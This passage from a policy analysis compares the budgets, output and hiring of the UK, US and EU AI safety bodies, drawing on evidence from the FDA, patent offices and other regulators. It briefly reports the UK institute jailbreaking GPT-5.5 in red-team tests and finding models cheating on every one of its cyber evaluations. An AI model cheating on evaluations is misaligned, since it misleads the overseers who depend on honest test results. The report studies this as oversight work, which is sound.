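### What the money has produced

The UK institute has produced the most work that outsiders can count. DSIT reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, up from the 16 that Ilott and Leung reported for its first year. If "more than 30" means 31 or 32, the institute tested only 15 or 16 in the next 16 months, so its monthly pace fell by 25% to 30%. However, newer models took far more effort to jailbreak, so the work per model probably grew, and the slower pace does not necessarily mean that the team did less work.

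Its most ambitious publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% by 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40% in two years. Models also outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts do laboratory work they could not otherwise have done. The government cautioned that these results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk.

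A report like this needs steady funding more than a large sum in any one year. A team has to give comparable tasks to successive generations of models, and if it loses its money or its people halfway through, it can't go back and test the models it missed under the same conditions. The AI Security Institute used the same approach in a study of models with downloadable weights. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

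The US centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, so both institutes published findings about the same model, although the British one had about eight times the budget. This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, and it shows that $10 million a year is enough for at least some useful evaluations. The difference in budgets is a poor measure of value for money, because DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so the evaluation needed no agreement with a developer, and the British budget also paid for grants, research, and tests of unreleased models.

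Dividing a budget by the number of tests is just as misleading. The UK institute has tested roughly a dozen models a year, so its £69 million works out at more than £5 million per model. But that money also paid for Inspect, which other governments use without contributing to its cost, so British tests look too expensive compared with theirs. The joint test of Kimi K3 also complicates the calculation, because both institutes can count it as their own.

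Some benefits don't appear in any list of publications. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it had started first. This is only an anecdote from 2024, but it suggests good work can earn an institute some of its access to models.

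The American centre published evaluations in 2026 and then stopped, and by August members of Congress were asking why. There was no budget cut to explain the change, as the centre had $10 million in 2024/25 and up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. Its leadership and independence are more likely explanations, because it had lost several people, including two directors in a few months, and officials later asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The centre may well still be testing models in private, in which case its output has fallen less than its publications suggest, but outsiders can no longer use the results.

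The EU AI Office has mostly produced rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed its code of practice. The office also published guidelines on what the AI Act requires of model developers. Its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how well it uses them. Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases against large online platforms, under a different law, produced no fines in their first year but persuaded some platforms to take compliance more seriously.

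British tests and the European code of practice have no sensible common measure. A code that changes how five large companies work could matter more than 30 evaluations, or it could produce a lot of paperwork and no extra safety.

### What a comparison of ten institutes can show

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) listed ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes in late 2024: the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. If all ten published an annual budget and someone found a fair way to score their results, a researcher could calculate the correlation between budgets and scores, a number from −1 to 1 that is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship.

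With ten institutes, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. A correlation of 0.5, which would be impressive in a study of public agencies, would have a 95% confidence interval here of about −0.19 to 0.86, so the data would be compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a very strong positive one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten institutes would fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

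Only three institutes have usable annual budget figures. Three institutes can be ranked in six orders, so a ranking by results would match the ranking by budget one time in six even if money made no difference. The UK institute has the most money and has published the most evaluations, but that could easily be due to chance.

Even with more data, the institutes' budgets would be hard to compare because their jobs differ. CSIS describes research, testing and guidance as their core work, but the Centre for Future Generations notes that the Singaporean centre and the EU AI Office also have to balance safety against other aims, such as encouraging people to use AI. Governments also divide the work between agencies differently. Alongside its institute's £120 million, the British government announced £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to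 find cyber vulnerabilities. Another country might give both jobs to its AI safety institute, which would then have a much larger budget than Britain's even if its government spent no more on safety.

A handful of cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The US centre's work shows that a body can publish a useful evaluation without tens of millions a year. Nor does a large budget guarantee access, since the UK institute could not test Mythos 5.1.

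Following one institute over several years is more informative than comparing ten in the same year, because its country and most of its duties stay the same. The American centre's silence is one example, and Britain's extra £120 million could provide another. If lack of money was the main thing holding the British institute back, its staff, computing and research should grow noticeably within a year or two. If the main problem was access to models, the number it tests before release should barely change. The comparison will be imperfect, since the political alarm behind the bigger budget could also improve access. It would still be worth making, and much easier if the government published the institute's total staff and the number of models it tests each year.

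### How much money and how many people would be enough

The British government arrived at its £60 million figure by working out what it would cost to continue the institute's existing activities, not by estimating the risk. This is a normal way to budget for an established agency, but it assumes that next year's job will be about the same size as this year's. The Treasury said the extra £120 million was for testing, research and technical standards, but did not explain how it had chosen the amount.

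In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, to give the US centre a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year through a separate spending law.

Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the number of duties it gave the centre and proposed $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried about harming the bill's chances later. The $20 million therefore seems to be what the bill's supporters thought could pass, and the $100 million seems to be a round number that Obernolte thought was closer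 to the centre's needs. Neither figure came with a published calculation. At the earlier exchange rate, $100 million would be more than the UK institute's £60 million but less than the £100 million its budget may rise to.

As a rough guide, if the US centre spent what the UK institute does per technical specialist, up to £690,000 (about $926,000), its present budget would support about 11 specialists, $20 million about 22, and $100 million about 108. The centre may be able to support more, particularly if it gives out fewer grants and borrows computing power from the rest of government. Even so, a team with $20 million would have to choose a few models, while one with $100 million could try to keep up with most of them.

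Money may not be enough to hire technical experts. Obernolte's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre can employ. He also withdrew an amendment to remove that limit, because the right number was not clear either. If Congress raises the budget to $100 million but keeps a low limit, the centre will be much like the hypothetical institute that had money for 100 posts and could fill only 40. It could spend the rest on contractors and computing, but it would need experts on its own staff to direct them. The centre also has no permanent director, which is unlikely to help it recruit.

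The Center for AI Policy compared the funding of each country's institute with private investment in AI there. It concluded that America was underspending, because it had announced the least money for its institute despite having far more private investment than the others. The group acknowledged that the comparison was not like for like. It had to combine annual budgets with multi-year totals and set-up grants, and private investment includes data centres, salaries and start-ups that will never build a dangerous model.

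The ratio also has a weakness that better data would not fix, because the cost of testing does not rise in proportion to investment in data centres. It depends on how many advanced models there are, how hard they are to test, and how thoroughly the government wants them tested. Institutes can also share the work, and CSIS argued that the network would let them avoid duplicating research. If the British institute has already tested an American model properly, the American one may only need to check the results. But most of the leading developers are in the US, so an American institute that relied on other countries' testing would be depending on foreigners to inspect American companies.

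The gap looks even bigger when measured against company revenue. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for most breaches by model developers, 3% of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. That implies turnover of more than €300 billion a year, or over €34 million an hour, so Alphabet takes in as much as the EU AI Office's entire set-up funding in less than an hour and a half. This is a good reason to worry about whether the office could sustain a long legal fight against such a company. It is a much weaker guide to how many testers the office needs, since checking a model costs a small fraction of what building one does.

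OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new British AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than three times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget. Credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but the offer still shows how easily two developers can match a government's spending in this field. Developers' spending on testing their own models for dangerous abilities would be a more useful comparison, but no developer appears to publish that figure.

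In Europe the debate has been about staffing. The think tank Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who cites the recommendation, does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so it is hard to tell how much the figure depends on its assumptions.

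The amount of hiring needed to reach 160 also depends heavily on which staff are counted. If the figure covers both the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, the office has 71 of them now and could have 111 by the end of 2027. It would then need 49 more over the following three years, or about 16 a year, which is slower than the Commission already plans for 2027 and would be a modest extension of existing plans. If only the safety unit counts, the office has about 36. Even with half of the new posts, it would have only 56 by the end of 2027 and would then need to add about 35 people a year, almost as many as the unit has now, which would require a different approach to hiring.

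For a more convincing estimate, the office would count the models it has to supervise, the evaluations it wants to run, the documents developers will send it and the investigations it expects to open, and then estimate the staff time each requires. The result would depend heavily on the assumptions. If an evaluation takes five people a year, as in the invented institute, 160 people doing nothing else could evaluate 32 models, but only 16 if it takes ten. The Digital Omnibus, this year's amendment to the AI Act, has also added to the workload by making the office responsible for AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

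It is unclear whether Europe could fill 160 posts. The Commission has begun advertising contract positions in both units, but approved posts can stay empty for months if the pay is too low or the procedure too slow. The UK institute is better placed to use new money because it has already recruited more than 100 technical staff. If its budget rises by £40 million a year and it spends the money as it does now, it could afford about 58 more. Recruiting the first 100 took nearly three years from the summer of 2023, so at the same pace the additional staff would take more than a year and a half to recruit.

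## What happens when a regulator's resources change

Nobody will know for a year or two what Britain's extra £120 million has done for its institute, but researchers have measured what happened when other regulators' staff, workload or time per case changed. Most of these studies follow one agency through a change, or compare similar cases that got different amounts of its attention, so they are better evidence of what resources do than a ranking of rich and poor agencies. Their results vary widely, largely because the agencies do different jobs.

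### Staff and speed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. From the 1970s to the 1990s its critics complained mostly that it was slow, and in the 1980s the average review took 29 months. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviews and spend the fees on more reviewers. Reviews got faster, and critics began to complain that industry money had made the agency hasty.

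Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000. For every 100 extra staff, reviews were 3.3 months shorter. The size of the FDA's staffing budget seemed to matter much more than whether the money came from taxpayers or drug companies. Staff numbers had been growing quickly for about five years before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) introduced company fees, because the federal government had raised the agency's budget, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The researchers therefore credited the faster approvals to the long rise in staff rather than to any particular feature of the Act, and one of them, Mark Fendrick, recommended hiring more people to speed up reviews.

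The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Carpenter's *Commands and Estimates* reports several versions of the calculation. Each estimates the chance that the FDA approves a drug in a given month if it has not already done so, so the calculation can include the 320 applications still unapproved when the data ended. Most versions compare drugs from the same company and for the same disease, and all allow for a steady trend over time. They differ in the mathematical shape they assume for review times. Depending on that choice, 100 more staff shortened the typical review by 2.4 to 6.0 months.

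Even the lower estimates are large. The FDA's drug centre had about 1,300 staff on average over the period, so 100 more was an increase of 8%. The typical review in these models took 22 to 26 months, so saving 3.3 months was a cut of 13% to 15%. Review times fell by a bigger percentage than staff numbers rose, which is what one would expect of an agency with a backlog. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from application to decision is

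T = 1 / (c − a)

where a is the number of applications that arrive each month and c is the number the agency can decide. An invented agency that receives 9 a month and can decide 10 takes one month on average. If it hires enough people to decide 11, the average falls to half a month, although its capacity has grown by only 10%. An agency that received the same 9 applications but could already decide 30 would save only a few hours by expanding its capacity by 10%.

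Adding staff can't keep shortening reviews at the same rate for ever. The drug centre grew from 1,041 people in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). If every 100 had saved 3.3 months, the additional 1,354 people would have shortened reviews by about 45 months, which is longer than the typical review originally took. The later recruits must therefore have saved less time than the earlier ones, so the estimate is useful for modest staffing changes around the average.

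The main weakness is that the FDA did not hire at random. Carpenter acknowledged that the study could not separate the effect of staff from the effects of other changes at the same time. Allowing for a steady trend helps with gradual improvements, such as those in office technology, because the estimate then depends on the years when staff grew unusually fast or slowly. It doesn't help if the FDA also reorganised its work in those years. Carpenter tried versions that allowed for changes of president and of congressional oversight, but a new working procedure inside the agency would be much harder to detect.

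Other researchers attribute more to the Act. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* credits it with cutting approval times by about 7.6% a year in its first phase. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Act's fees paid for staff. They disagree about whether the Act also sped up approvals in other ways, most obviously through the deadlines that came with the money.

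### Time per case and the quality of decisions

The drug companies wanted review deadlines in return for their fees. Under the Act, the FDA had six months to review a "priority" drug, one that offered a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months to review a standard drug, which fell to 10 after 1997. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its reviewers' salaries.

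The deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the chance had fallen to about one-twelfth of its peak. Before the Act, approvals were less common in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

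The claim that the rush made medicines less safe is much more controversial. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, which they defined as withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American label. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the correction raised the share of near-deadline drugs with problems from 14% to 15% and the share of other drugs with problems from 3% to 5%. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too.

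The correction did not change the conclusion, but it reduced the risk for near-deadline drugs from nearly five times that of other drugs to three times. The finding also depends on few drugs. The corrected percentages represent about 13 problem drugs among the 88 near-deadline drugs and 11 among the 226 others. The gap of 10 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18. If the near-deadline group had three fewer problem drugs and the other group three more, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test.

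Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs and controlling for more factors, including the disease, how new the treatment was and how many drugs the company had already taken through the process. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so a few more cases could change the second number a lot.

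They suspected that the damage happened at the end of a review. By then the FDA has usually decided that a drug works, but it still has to settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks, and these may suffer when a deadline is near. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees was consistent with this, but only suggestive. If they are right, the FDA may have approved good drugs with inadequate warnings, without necessarily approving any it should have rejected.

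Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed the whole result, arguing that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After they cleaned the data and added controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so not neutral, but the agency had already been right about errors in the earlier study. Even with clean data, a drug may still be under review near the deadline because its evidence is complicated, and complicated drugs could cause more trouble whenever the FDA approves them. So although the bunching of decisions is well established, the harm to patients is plausible but unproven.

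Patents provide better evidence that rushing lowers quality. The US patent office gives each examiner a set number of hours per application and cuts that number by 10% to 15% with each promotion, until the most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, according to Frakes and Wasserman, so a typical promotion takes away two or three hours.

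Frakes and Wasserman (2014; journal version 2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time to review applications. With less time, the same examiners scrutinised applications less closely and granted more patents, and the extra patents were worse than average. Without that last finding, the higher grant rate might have meant that senior examiners had become better at recognising good inventions.

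Earlier research had found that experienced examiners grant more patents. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had some evidence that this was not just because the more generous examiners stayed in the job (Written Description, 2014). Following the same examiner over time deals with that problem, since an examiner who was always generous would have been generous before the promotion too. It can't rule out other effects of seniority, such as more confidence or less supervision, which could also lead to more grants. However, experience tends to build up gradually, while a promotion cuts the hours allotted to each application all at once, so a change that follows promotions is more likely to be due to the reduced time.

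A shortage of resources had different effects at the two agencies because they treat unfinished reviews differently. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so too few reviewers meant long delays. A patent application is presumed valid when it arrives, and the examiner has to find a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time grants the patent. A patent office with too little examining time can therefore look efficient to anyone who counts only the applications it processes.

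### Where the extra effort goes

More effort can also achieve little if an agency directs it to the wrong places. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories polluted heavily despite strict limits. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, and compared these with plants inspected as before. Random selection removed the usual worry with such comparisons, that the plants inspected most often are the worst polluters to begin with.

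The plants that received twice as many inspections complied only slightly better. Because of how the regulator allocated the extra visits, Duflo and colleagues did not conclude that more inspections are a waste of money.

The researchers explain that the experiment gave the regulator more inspections but required it to assign the extra ones at random, whereas its officials normally chose where to go. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose, so many of the extra inspections went to plants with little to correct.

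To separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of how targets are chosen, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the regulator. In the model, officials have a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and send inspectors where they expect the largest reduction. The researchers took some of the model's key numbers from the experiment. They estimated that the regulator concentrates its discretionary visits heavily on the plants it expects to be dirtiest, which may receive ten a year, while half of the plants receive fewer than one.

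They then used the model to simulate the effects of other rules. Inspections assigned at officials' discretion reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. But the officials had poor information about pollution, so they often chose wrongly, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

An invented example shows why even rough knowledge of which plants pollute most can be so valuable. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are heavy polluters, and that an inspection makes a heavy polluter cut its emissions by 10 tonnes and any other plant by 1 tonne. Ten random inspections will reach one heavy polluter on average and save 19 tonnes. If half the plants that officials choose are heavy polluters, ten inspections will save 55 tonnes, nearly three times as much. With perfect information, they would save 100 tonnes. Doubling the random inspections to 20 would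 save 38 tonnes on average, still less than ten inspections based on rough knowledge.

The experiment is strong evidence that random inspections did little. The threefold advantage is less certain because it comes from a simulation, not from a second trial in which the regulator could use extra inspections as it liked. The model also assumes that officials try to reduce pollution as much as possible. If they chose some plants because of complaints, for convenience or for worse reasons, the model may overstate how well they targeted inspections. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to judge a regulator's achievements by its number of inspections. Better targeting can achieve more without a bigger budget, as researchers have also found with workplace inspections.

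In banking, extra attention from supervisors did seem to help. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks through 12 regional districts. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used records of how supervisors spent their time and found that the largest banks in each district received more attention, even after allowing for their actual size, complexity and risk.

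A bank with $20 billion in assets might be the biggest in one district and only the tenth biggest in another, so two almost identical banks could receive different amounts of supervision because of how they ranked locally. Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar ones elsewhere. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. If supervisors had simply frightened them out of lending, one would expect them to have grown more slowly or made less profit, but they did neither.

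The matching can only account for differences that the researchers could measure. The largest bank in a district may also be more cautious because it has a local reputation to protect, which could explain some of the effect. The New York Fed lists other research that instead uses changes in the size at which a bank qualifies for certain reviews, and banks' distance from the nearest supervisory office. It also cites work by Delis and colleagues in which banks became less risky after formal enforcement actions. These approaches have different weaknesses, so local reputation is unlikely to explain all of their results.

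Bank supervision was most valuable in downturns, so Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues (2020) argued in *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* that researchers should judge it over a complete economic cycle. A finance ministry that reviewed the supervisors' budget after five calm years would find costs and very little benefit. An AI safety institute might face the same problem if its main contribution is to prevent or limit rare disasters.

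The bank study measures how supervisors divided their time among banks, not the total time they spent. If the largest banks got more hours because smaller ones got fewer, some of the gain came at the smaller banks' expense, and hiring more supervisors for all banks might have a different effect.

Research on stock markets does compare total resources. In 2006 La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer concluded that investors' ability to sue helped stock markets develop, while enforcement by public authorities made almost no difference. They had measured public enforcement mainly by each regulator's legal powers. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, measured regulators' resources instead and got the opposite result. In a 2008 draft, they described comparing staff numbers and budgets with standard measures of a stock market's development, such as the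 total value of its shares and the volume of trading. Countries whose regulators had more people and money had more developed markets.

This is a correlation between countries, so causation could easily run the other way. A large stock market gives a government a reason to want a large regulator and the fees to pay for one. Countries that are good at running regulators may also be good at many other things that investors like. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024), a summary of a book chapter, cites later studies that also contradict the 2006 finding. These studies make it more likely that public enforcement does some good, but they do not settle how much of that good a bigger budget would buy. The more useful lesson is that the choice of measure matters, since the same regulators looked useless when researchers counted their powers but important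 when they counted their staff.

### How far this applies to testing AI models

Extra staff helped most at the FDA, which had a backlog of applications, reviewers who broadly knew how to assess them, and people it could hire. Extra inspections in Gujarat achieved little, even though the inspectors knew how to inspect a factory, because the experiment assigned the inspections at random rather than to the plants officials expected to pollute most. AI safety institutes meet some of these conditions for some of their work.

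Most institutes don't have a queue like the FDA's. In Britain and America, a developer can release a model whether or not the institute has finished testing it, so a shortage of testers causes little visible delay but leads to less thorough tests, or none. An AI tester is more like a patent examiner, because if the tester finds nothing in the time available, the model goes ahead. More money could therefore be valuable even if the institute tested the same number of models, provided it spent more hours on each.

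The UK institute, for example, took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. A team that stopped after five would have missed the jailbreak and might have reported that the safeguards held. The time needed is also rising, and grew by a factor of 40 between the two models in the institute's earlier comparison. If a future model took 40 times as long as GPT-5.5, the work would take one person 240 hours, or about six working weeks. Patent examiners lose time when they are promoted, but AI testers can run short of time because models get harder to break, in which case a fixed budget buys less scrutiny each year.

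Late results are also less useful in AI testing than in medicine. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) projected that if FDA drug reviews took nine months longer, only three months' worth of approvals would still fall within the first year. That would be bad for waiting patients, but the reviews would still be useful when they arrived because the drugs would be the same. An AI model may have been replaced by then. For an institute that tests models before release, a few extra people at the right time could therefore be more useful than a larger number who arrive after the developer has moved on to another model.

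Whether more staff would speed up the work depends on which part of it they do. Some testing is now fairly routine, because an institute that has built a set of questions or a simulated network can run it on each new model. For this testing, more staff and computing power should produce more results, much as more drug reviewers did. But the UK institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so even routine testing needs skilled supervision to keep a larger team from missing the cheating and producing more wrong results.

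Other questions have no settled method, such as exactly how to establish that a model is not hiding an ability, or that a safeguard will still work on a system much more capable than today's. FDA reviewers can check whether a clinical trial followed accepted rules, but for some AI risks the testers still have to write the rules. Funding that work is closer to funding research, since it might produce a test that every institute uses for years or nothing at all. The FDA figure of 3.3 months per 100 staff cannot be used to predict the result.

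AI safety institutes can choose which developers to watch more easily than the regulator in Gujarat could choose where to inspect, because a small number of companies make the most capable models. But it is harder for them to know what to look for, because each model can do an enormous variety of things, and the dangerous ones may appear only with an unusual request or a particular set of tools. Testing behaviours at random would waste most of the effort, much as random inspections did. If an institute doubled its tests without getting better at choosing what to test, it could get twice as many reassuring results with hardly any improvement in safety.

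The FDA's drug centre is the best example of an agency that got better results by adding people, but it grew slowly, from 1,041 to 2,395 staff over 24 years, or about 3.5% a year. If the UK institute hired the 58 or so specialists that another £40 million a year could pay for, its technical staff would grow by more than half. At the FDA's average pace, that growth would take 13 years. The institute has grown much faster so far and may well continue to, but the FDA studies can't show what happens to the quality of the work when an agency expands by half in a year or two. Experienced staff would have to spend time training new staff, and could leave for higher pay, just as examiners can leave when an agency relocates their office.

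The EU AI Office is likely to benefit more predictably from new staff than the other institutes, at least for part of its work. It checks documents from developers against written rules, a job new recruits can learn, and unread documents can build up into a backlog. The models stay on the market in the meantime, so any harm from the delay falls on users, and developers have little reason to complain. Research on securities regulators suggests that the office's enforcement powers will have little effect unless the two units responsible, with 71 people between them, have enough staff to use them.

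## Recruiting and keeping technical experts

The EU AI Office has often been slow to hire new staff. In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that candidates were taking other jobs while they waited for the office to process their applications. The UK institute had about 250 staff by then, 90 or so of them technical. It had more money than the European office, but it also had more freedom over whom it hired and what it paid them, so its larger budget may not be the main reason it grew faster.

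### From an approved post to a working expert

An institute turns its budget into expertise in stages. First, someone has to approve a post and set its salary. The institute then has to find eligible applicants, hire one before another employer does, and keep that person long enough to be useful.

The EU AI Office has not been able to hire as many people as it planned. In September 2025 it had just over 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In June 2026 it had a little over 140.

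Pay is the most obvious difference between the EU AI Office and the UK institute. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares basic salaries, converted to dollars, at both bodies and at the European offices of leading AI companies.

| Type of job | EU AI Office | UK institute | AI companies in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior technical | $52,000–109,000 | $126,000–175,000 | $241,000–422,000 |
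| Legal | $52,000–109,000 | $58,000–101,000 | $199,000–290,000 |
| Policy | $52,000–109,000 | $49,000–74,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

The UK institute's lowest salary for a senior technical job is 16% higher than the European Commission's highest, but the institute pays its policy staff less than the Commission does. It pays far more for the skills that are hardest to find, while the Commission has one pay range for all three kinds of work. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to attract people from companies.

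The table exaggerates the gap between British and EU pay because EU officials pay very little tax. If British specialists paid a third of their salary in tax and European ones a tenth, the best-paid British specialist would take home 19% more than the best-paid European one, compared with 61% more before tax. The company salaries are less reliable than the others because employees report them on websites, and they leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

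Eligibility rules limit who can apply, regardless of pay. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this. The UK institute, by contrast, advertises that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that there are very few European AI experts, and that many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

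Hiring at the Commission takes several months, and the cost of that delay depends on how long people stay. If a specialist stays for s years on average and the office needs h years to find a replacement, the share of time that a post is empty is

v = h / (s + h)

Suppose specialists stay for three years and each replacement takes nine months. Each post is then empty for nine months out of every 45, or 20% of the time. A unit with 40 posts would be missing eight people on average, even though its budget covered all 40. If the unit cut its hiring time to three months, it would be missing only three. If it instead persuaded people to stay for six years, which would probably cost a lot more, it would still be missing four or five.

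The formula doesn't account for how slow hiring lowers the quality of recruits. The strongest candidates are the most likely to have other offers, so an office that takes nine months to decide will tend to lose them first. It may eventually fill every post and still have a weaker team than it could have hired on the same budget.

### Senior posts and departures

The EU AI Office took even longer to fill two of its most important jobs. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico's reporting. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the office, also led the unit during that time, while the office was overseeing the code of practice and preparing to enforce the AI Act.

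In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. This may matter less because Simon Möller, who came from Google, leads the technical side, and a head who knows how the Commission works might get things done faster. Still, choosing an insider after searching for a year and a half suggests that the Commission couldn't attract a suitable outside expert or didn't especially want one.

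The other job was Lead Scientific Adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later. Verdict reported that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, by the time enforcement began in August 2026. A small budget can't explain either delay, since each involved a single salary.

The UK institute found its first technical leaders much sooner. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023, just before the institute's launch, to become its chief technology officer. Perrigo reported in *Time* that Leung took a big pay cut and thought it worthwhile for the chance to shape how governments deal with AI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the institute that December and started work the following April.

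Irving has since left. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit research organisation there. He planned to keep advising the institute and thought it had plenty of talented people to carry on the work, but it does not appear to have announced a successor. A pay rise would probably not have kept him, so even a well-funded institute must be able to replace its best people.

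Some staff have moved between the two bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the UK institute for the EU AI Office, and at least two people went the other way in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. These cases are too few to show which body keeps its staff longer. Neither body seems to publish how many technical staff leave each year, which outsiders would need to know to compare them.

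### What Britain's larger budget bought

The UK institute began with £100 million and the EU AI Office with €46.5 million, a gap that Transformer gave as one possible reason for Britain's faster hiring. The comparison is weak because the European figure was only set-up funding. Working out how much Britain's hiring advantages cost would be a better way to judge how much the money mattered.

The midpoint of the UK pay range for senior technical staff is about $70,000 above the European midpoint. For 100 specialists, the difference comes to $7 million (about £5.2 million) a year, which is less than a tenth of the institute's £60 million budget. That figure is probably an overestimate, since some of the 100 must be junior. The Commission could match British pay for the 40 or so people in the EU's safety unit for about $2.8 million (€2.4 million) a year, before pensions and other extras. It found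 €46.5 million to set up the office, so it could probably afford this too.

Britain's other advantages in recruitment cost even less. Letting foreigners apply is free, and quicker decisions require only the time of the people who make them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. The institute also benefited from starting in London, where many AI researchers already lived, an advantage unrelated to its budget or management.

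The larger budget paid for more posts. An office with half the money could have offered the same salaries, but to fewer people. Money may also have made the jobs more attractive by providing the computing power researchers want for their experiments. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office has no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs. Supercomputers are expensive, even if much of the cost falls on another part of the government's budget.

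The work is also different. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that many people at the UK institute can focus entirely on advanced models because the institute doesn't have to enforce a law. Some researchers would choose that over checking companies' documents even if both jobs paid the same. Britain's budget allowed for so many posts, but the institute's freedom over pay and nationality probably did more to fill the technical ones.

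### When staff leave and the money stays

Agencies often lose money and experts at the same time, so it is hard to tell which loss harmed their work. Relocations can separate the two effects, because many staff may refuse to move when a government transfers their office to another city, even though the office's duties and funding remain much the same.

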